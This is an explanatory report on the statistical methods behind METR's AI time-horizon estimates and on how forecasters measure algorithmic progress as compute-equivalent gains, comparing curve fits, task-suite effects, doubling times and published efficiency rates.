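The 80% horizon is very sensitive to the slope, β. If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours when β is 0.6 and 2.1 hours when β is 0.8. Writing for METR in December 2025, one of the researchers behind the measure warned that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate, because two constants cannot fit the top and the bottom of the curve separately. Improving on very long tasks can even shorten a model's 80% horizon.

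The 50% horizon can also differ from an estimate based on raw success rates. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's first task suite. The model succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but failed every attempt at tasks of two to four hours. These rates would put its 50% point near two hours, but the logistic curve put it at 59 minutes. The separate rates are not much more reliable, since the two-to-four-hour range had only six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests.

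### How short tasks change the estimate for long ones

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. METR described this as a mistake. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected those of earlier models less. The published figure for Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, fell from about 14.5 hours in February to 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction.

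A related problem was that failures on very short tasks still flattened the fitted curve. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the logistic curve predicts that a model will fail a one-minute task only 0.14% of the time. Real models fail such tasks more often, and each failure greatly reduces the curve's likelihood because its predicted probability is so low. A slope of 0.6 raises the predicted failure rate to 1.9%, so an occasional failure reduces the likelihood much less.

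A flatter curve also crosses 50% later. If a model passes 70% of attempts at four-hour tasks, a logistic curve through that point reaches 50% at about 10 hours with a slope of 0.9, but at about 16 hours with a slope of 0.6. Results on many tasks well beyond 16 hours would show which slope is right, but the suite has few of them.

To measure the effect, METR replaced every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success and fitted the curve again. Although this change could only improve the model's results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Other models' 50% horizons changed much less, probably because the suite has more tasks on both sides of their horizons.

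### Other curves, and no curve

METR then tried eleven alternatives. Some still used a formula but changed its shape or how it was fitted. One gave all models the same slope, and another capped success at 99.5%, so that even a trivial task has some risk of failure. A third used the Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis and treats failure as becoming more likely as the task goes on.

Four of the alternatives were non-parametric, which means that they did not impose one formula on the whole range of task lengths:

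- Local regression fits a line around each task length, using the nearest half of the data and giving closer tasks more weight.
- A monotone spline works as it did for benchmark scores, except that here it can never rise as tasks get longer.
- Isotonic regression also requires success never to rise with length, but does not require a smooth curve.
- A rolling average takes the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

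For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon, and many raised the 80% horizon. The table compares four of the parametric methods. METR published the adjusted values, which allow for errors in the task lengths, and the percentage change from each adjustment. The unadjusted values are approximate because they are calculated from those percentages.

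| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Adjusted 50% horizon | Adjusted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 7.1 hours | 85 minutes |
| Logistic, slope shared by all models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 7.9 hours | 90 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 6.8 hours | 74 minutes |

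Local regression gave an unadjusted 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, close to the ordinary logistic curve's estimate. The 50% and 80% horizons together imply a slope of about 0.6 for the curve fitted to Opus 4.6 alone and about 0.84 for the shared curve. The shared curve is steeper, which explains why its 50% horizon is shorter and its 80% horizon is longer.

METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the model's results on the missing family. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures. Fitting a separate slope for each model should reduce bias, since the true slopes may differ, but METR concluded that this did not justify the extra noise from estimating so many slopes. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits performed about equally well. The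 shared-slope curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon about 30% below the published one.

This mainly tests interpolation, because other families usually contain tasks about as long as the missing ones. It supports pooling the slope across models, but it cannot show how often models would succeed on tasks longer than any in the suite.

### One flexible curve for every model

Nguyen and Fithian carried the pooling further in October 2026, using 26 models. They suspected that difficulty for AI doesn't rise linearly with the logarithm of human time, so they replaced the logistic curve's linear relation with a monotone spline shared by all the models. This spline predicted better than the shared-slope logistic curve, which the separate splines METR had earlier fitted to each model had not done.

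Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller version based on item-response theory, a statistical approach used for exams that estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from the same results. Both versions had lower average errors than the shared-slope curve on all twelve measures. These measures overlap considerably because they combine four scores with three ways of weighting the same held-out tasks.

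The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step. Much of the gain in accuracy came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The logistic curve could not level off in the flat region, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

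Repeated attempts at a task also add less information than their number suggests. In the same data, 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Running a model eight times on a task mostly shows whether it can do that task, so more attempts are a poor substitute for more tasks.

### The choice of tasks

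METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Its confidence intervals reflect this, because it calculates them by resampling task families, tasks and attempts. They often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate, and for Opus 4.6 the interval is 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Nearly all reasonable curves give estimates within these intervals.

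A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained on it by accident. Removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons little, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. No reasonable change of curve had as large an effect. Almost all of the difference came from the machine-learning research problems of RE-Bench. On four of the five such problems in the suite, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR regards the scores as legitimate. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at problems where the goal is to make something run faster or score higher, and the suite happened to contain several long ones.

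Longer tasks narrow the uncertainty, but they are expensive to time. When METR introduced the current suite, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. However, people had completed only 5 of those 31 tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

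These estimates can be far off. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Because of this noise, the lengths of the tasks listed as longest are likely to be overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. When METR capped all lengths at eight hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%.

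For the adjusted values in the table, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, refitted the horizons, and extrapolated the resulting trend backwards to estimate the horizon without any noise. The adjustment lowered the four methods' estimates from 8.4–12.0 hours to 6.8–7.9 hours. This agreement is encouraging, but all four adjustments use the same extrapolation, which assumes an exponential shape. METR says it cannot rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. Local regression has no adjusted 50% horizon because, with the added noise, its curve sometimes never fell to 50%.

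These results all concern software work. In another METR study, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

### The doubling time

Errors in individual horizons have a limited effect on forecasts of growth. If the true horizon today is two-thirds of the published one, a forecast date moves by about 0.6 of a doubling time, or roughly four months if horizons double every 196 days and under two months if they double every 89 days. If every horizon were off by the same factor, the slope would not change.

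Other ways of estimating the horizons also give an exponential trend. One reader of *How to game the METR plot* replaced the logistic curve with local linear regression and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. A METR employee got another exponential from a deliberately crude straight-line fit. The employee suggested that this happens because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and the models' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate, so each extra point of score multiplies the horizon by about the same factor.

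The critique had also reproduced the trend from each model's overall accuracy alone, assuming a slope of 0.7 for every model and ignoring which tasks the model had solved. The exponential trend therefore depends little on the logistic curve, but a good deal on which tasks METR chose and how long it judged them to be.

METR found this when it changed its task suite. The table shows the doubling times on the old and new tasks, and the horizon that the new doubling times would imply two years after a horizon of 12 hours.

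| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Horizon after two years, from 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 160 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 570 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 3,600 hours |

The first row changed little partly because METR did not retest the earliest models and used their old horizons in both columns. In the second row, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the GPT-5 estimate by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days on the new suite.

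The choice of starting year affects the forecast far more than the choice of curve. At about 167 working hours a month, the forecast of 160 hours is just under a month of work, while the forecast of 3,600 hours is almost two years. Both use a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they differ in whether the forecaster believes that growth sped up around 2024 and will stay at the new rate.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the new suite appeared, argues for such a break. It estimates that growth was about threefold a year before 2024 and has been about tenfold a year since, a doubling time of about 110 days. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of training compute. If so, extrapolating the recent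 rate several years ahead would give too high a forecast, even if that rate is measured correctly.

Some of the apparent speed-up could come from errors in the estimated task lengths. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the acceleration measured in 2025. Such an error would hardly affect the trend since 2019, which covers a roughly 10,000-fold range of task lengths.

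### Four paths through the same data

Growth could also speed up or slow down gradually. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested this with a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a range of plausible values for each constant and narrows it using the data. It estimated task difficulty, model ability and the path of ability over time together, instead of fitting horizons first and a trend afterwards. It tried four paths for ability. A linear path makes horizons grow exponentially, a quadratic path allows growth to accelerate, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating path levels off.

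All four fit the results about equally well and had similar scores for how well they were estimated to predict omitted data, but they led to very different forecasts. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with the 95% interval in brackets. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's work on when AI could automate coding.

| Path of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
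|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval is conditional on its path being right, so none includes the uncertainty about which path is right. The power law's constants suggested acceleration, but it did not score clearly better than the linear path. Another path in the analysis has ability becoming infinite at a finite date. Fitting it to the data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so the data contain almost no information about such a date.

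A METR researcher replied that METR's data go back to 2019, further than the data in the main analysis. He guessed that only the linear path and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. The analyst then refitted the four paths to all the available data and found their scores even closer together. But the longer series has a visible kink, which is hard to fit with a single smooth path.

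They also disagreed about the 80% horizon. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so "80% success" can refer to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to a randomly chosen task of that length. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50%, but at 80% the hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For a model that the METR researcher took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

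The original version of the critique claimed that METR measured only typical tasks and therefore overstated reliability tenfold. METR's staff answered that their curve is closer to the second definition, because they fit it to all the tasks of each length, both hard and easy. The analyst accepted that METR's figure did not describe typical tasks, but did not agree that it matched the second definition. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model using the second definition, and his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's, whereas the reanalysis had put them at about a tenth of METR's. He suggested that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The two Bayesian models thus differed by a factor of about 20, mainly because they handled the tasks that nobody had timed differently.

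Even the logistic curve gives no usable answer for higher reliability. Extending the two fits of Opus 4.6 to 99% success gives a horizon of about 20 seconds with the model's own slope and about 2 minutes with the shared slope. METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. That estimate is reasonable because a model that passes 300 independent tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. Broken tasks would also have to make up well under 1% of the suite, or every model would appear to fall short of 99%.

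### At the end of the task suite

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The result doesn't help choose between the doubling times, because three months of growth from 12 hours would give about 16.5 hours at the slow rate and 24 at the fast one, both above the lower bound of 16.

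In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected to claims that Mythos had "broken" the chart. He argued that the suite still had plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95% success. He is right about 80%, where horizons are much shorter and more tasks lie on both sides of them. But METR's 80% figure depends heavily on the slope, and the suite is too small to measure 95% success with any precision.

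On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which examined public models on abilities that could help speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the assessment added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially. The models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

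If longer tasks also require more judgement, a lower success rate on them could reflect either their length or the change in the type of task, so their results do not simply extend the old curve. Forecasts of month-long horizons have the same problem. METR noted in December 2025 that all its tasks were self-contained, while most human projects lasting months involve working with other people.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that METR's trend does not hold for ordinary work. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This suggests that forecasters should not treat a horizon on the chart as the length of project that a company can hand over to a model. It does not show that METR fitted its own results badly, since the tasks are different.

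Other evidence from the same month suggests faster progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This finding is based on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, not on time horizons, and covers only one developer. If time horizons sped up too, a straight line fitted to the horizons of earlier releases would forecast too little progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup and, as of October 2026, attributed most of it to the use of AI in the research itself.

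## How much compute better training methods save

Developers improve their models by using more compute and by finding better training methods. To put both on one scale, forecasters usually measure a better method by how much compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the FLOP, they count a run that uses it as twice as large. Multiplying physical compute by this efficiency factor gives effective compute. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and forecasters use the old scaling law to predict performance at that larger amount.

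### One multiplier or a function of compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the efficiency factor, called the compute-equivalent gain, as a function f(C) of the old method's compute C. The new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). An experiment at a single budget C0 measures only f(C0), so a forecaster who applies that multiplier at every scale assumes that f is constant.

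Suppose that both methods follow power laws with the same loss floor. The loss above the floor is A1·C^(−α1) for the old method and A2·C^(−α2) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the new method's compute gives

f(C) = (A1/A2)^(1/α2) · C^(1 − α1/α2)

The gain is constant only if the exponents are equal. If the new method has the larger exponent, its advantage grows with scale.

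In an invented example, the gain is 2 at 10^18 FLOP and doubles with every three orders of magnitude.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | True gain | Compute the new method needs | Forecast if the gain stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2 | 5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^17 |
| 10^21 | 4 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^20 |
| 10^24 | 8 | 1.25 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 |

At 10^24 FLOP, assuming the gain is the same as at small scale understates it by a factor of four. A small difference in slope, such as an exponent of 0.167 instead of 0.15, is enough to cause this.

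When the gain varies with compute, its size also depends on whether the forecaster fixes the compute of the old run or the new one. The gain of 8 applies to replacing an old run of 10^24 FLOP. A new run of 10^24 FLOP matches an old one of about 10^25 FLOP, which is a gain of about 10.

### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which innovations had produced the historical gains. They took their benchmark from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

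One experiment trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time, and measured how each change affected the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. It used that threshold because it was the lowest loss that every variant reached.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each block | Normalizing after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
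| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine decay of the learning rate | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

The gains from different methods overlap, so multiplying them overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured a factor of 1.33 when they reverted the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule together, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55. However, the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7, which suggests much less overlap.

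Replacing an LSTM, the main type of language model before the Transformer, with a modern Transformer gave a total gain of 7.9 times at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues did not test three other improvements but took rough estimates from earlier research: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which activate only part of the network for each token), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying all four gains gives about 76, far below 22,000.

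### The gains that grew with scale

The team then looked for innovations whose gain increases with compute. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and two kinds of Transformer with 1.6 to 29 million, one modern and one with the four older components. The largest Transformer run took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the 6ND rule. They subtracted an assumed loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to each family's best results. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.089 for the older Transformers and 0.093 for the modern ones.

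The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore rose with scale, from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. The choice of optimizer hardly affected the slope. Gundlach and colleagues also treat the four component changes as independent of scale. However, if the difference of 0.004 between the two Transformer exponents persisted, the gain from those changes would double over about seven orders of magnitude of compute.

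They also calculated the gain from switching from the split between model size and data that Kaplan and colleagues recommended to the Chinchilla split. Assuming that the Chinchilla loss surface is correct, they worked out the loss of a run that follows the earlier rule and how much compute an optimally split run would need to match it. Their formula gives a gain of a factor of 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, 1.1 at 10^18, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24, so someone who experimented only at 10^18 FLOP could have concluded that the split hardly mattered.

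This calculation uses the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper, which Epoch AI found to be inaccurate. With Epoch AI's refitted constants, the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is about 2.4 instead of 3.7.

### Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute level of 2023. The total gain was a factor of 3,360. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers with the earlier split contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla split 3.7, and everything else 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts models. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The reconstructed total falls short of the 22,000 estimate by a factor of 6.5, so it accounts for about 81% of the historical gain, also on a logarithmic scale.

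Most of that explanation rests on extrapolation. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times the compute of the largest Transformer run. The LSTM curve must be extrapolated even further, because the published constants roughly reproduce the combined 1,300-fold gain only if the Transformer has the 2023 budget. To match that Transformer, an LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP, about a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM run. If the LSTM had the 2023 budget instead, the gain would be only about 230-fold.

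The result also depends heavily on the slopes. When the researchers changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The fits look precise, with 95% intervals of at most ±0.001 on the exponents, but those intervals do not include error from poor tuning. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier research on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM slope. If poor settings hurt the larger LSTMs most, the measured slope is too shallow and the extrapolated gain is too high.

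Results at larger scales offer some support for Gundlach and colleagues' curves. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compared published translation systems directly, without fitting a curve. One Transformer matched an older system using 1/23 of the compute, and a larger Transformer matched another system using 1/52. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give a gain of the same order, about 77-fold, at 2017 compute levels. But two pairs of translation systems are weak evidence of how the gain changes with scale.

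Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from mixture-of-experts models at a factor of about 7 and expect it to be largest in very large models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assume a factor of 2 at every scale. If the gain does grow with scale, the reconstruction leaves out some scale-dependent progress.

### The same shift for every model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated efficiency from released models instead of experiments. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability score per model. Their method assumes that a model's result on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability S to training compute F:

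S = k·ln F + b

The slope k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Better methods raise b and leave k unchanged, so they add the same capability at every compute budget. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Ho and colleagues separated the two influences by estimating the slope, k, within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is highly uncertain because k is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family's slope of 0.20 gives a fourfold annual gain, while the Llama 3.1 family's slope of 0.12 gives a twentyfold one. The full range of estimates for the annual gain was 1 to 50 times.

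Ho and colleagues also illustrated what would happen if better methods raised k instead. In a hypothetical case, k rises from 0.15 to 0.18, and the old and new lines meet at 10^21 FLOP. The new method then needs 1.5 times less compute to match an old run of 10^22 FLOP and 4.6 times less to match one of 10^25 FLOP, so no single multiplier describes the saving. They could not test this possibility because they had too few frontier models at widely different levels of compute.

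They did make separate estimates for narrow bands of capability, by fitting a trend to the models that had reached each band with the least compute so far. The estimated gains ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and did not steadily rise or fall with capability. Such estimates depend on very few models. For instance, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and roughly matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

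### Why published rates differ

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gives a still higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It draws a trend through the models that reached a given level with less training compute than any before them.

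| Source | Compute saved per year | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | About 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1×, partly extrapolated | Selected pretraining innovations, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6×, range 1–50× | Benchmark capability of frontier models |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Catching up with an existing capability, including post-training, 2023–2025 |

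Over three years, annual factors of 3, 6 and 60 compound to 27, 216 and 216,000, respectively. But the estimates do not all measure the same quantity. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which the 2024 estimate left out. Catch-up rates track the most compute-efficient models, which are not necessarily the most capable. They can also include savings from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate because a distilled model's own training compute does not include the larger model's contribution.

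Their central estimate rose from 6 to 9 when they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models. Changing how they estimated the slope had a larger effect. For the capability frontier, a single slope fitted to all models gave 2.7, while a regression on compute and release date gave 20. The single slope is probably too steep because it includes the effect of better methods, as does a curve of published scores against compute.

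Similar rates can also come from different definitions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three published estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One comes from Epoch AI's analysis of training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the prices of open models, so their agreement is weak evidence for a common rate.

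The measured efficiency gain also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without inventing anything new. Efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over them grows with compute, while efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. A forecaster who extrapolated the 63% growth would predict continuing improvement in methods when only the amount of compute had changed.

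### When compute stops growing

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain in an appendix what a constant multiplier can do to a forecast. The usual model is

S = A·T

where S is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. Researchers rarely observe A directly, so they calculate it as S/T and attribute whatever compute does not explain to better methods. As an extreme alternative, the appendix proposes

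S = min(A, T)·T

Here better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² however much the methods improve.

Suppose that A and T both start at 1 and grow fourfold a year for three years, reaching 64. Both formulas then give a capability of 4,096. Compute now stops growing, while methods keep improving at the same rate. After two more years, the usual model gives 65,536 and the alternative still gives 4,096. If the alternative is right, the usual model's forecast is sixteen times too high, and more data from the first three years could not have revealed the error, because both formulas fit those years equally well.

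This assumption also affects forecasts of AI systems speeding up AI research. The paper's main calculation assumes that a 1% improvement in methods is worth as much as 1% more training compute, because scaling studies measure only the effect of compute. Under the alternative formula with A above T, 1% more compute raises capability by 2%, but a 1% improvement in methods doesn't raise it at all. Automated research could then produce better methods without producing more capable models until compute caught up.

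Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach and colleagues' results show "conclusively" that the constant-multiplier model is misspecified. That seems too strong, given how far those results extrapolate and how uncertain the LSTM tuning is. The small-scale experiments show a gain that grows with compute, but they don't show that capability would stop improving on a fixed budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious, treating scale dependence as only weak evidence against inferring the extent of future algorithmic progress from past progress.

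The appendix also gives a reason progress might continue. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Past trends cannot show how well they would succeed, because those trends come from a period in which the largest training budgets kept growing.
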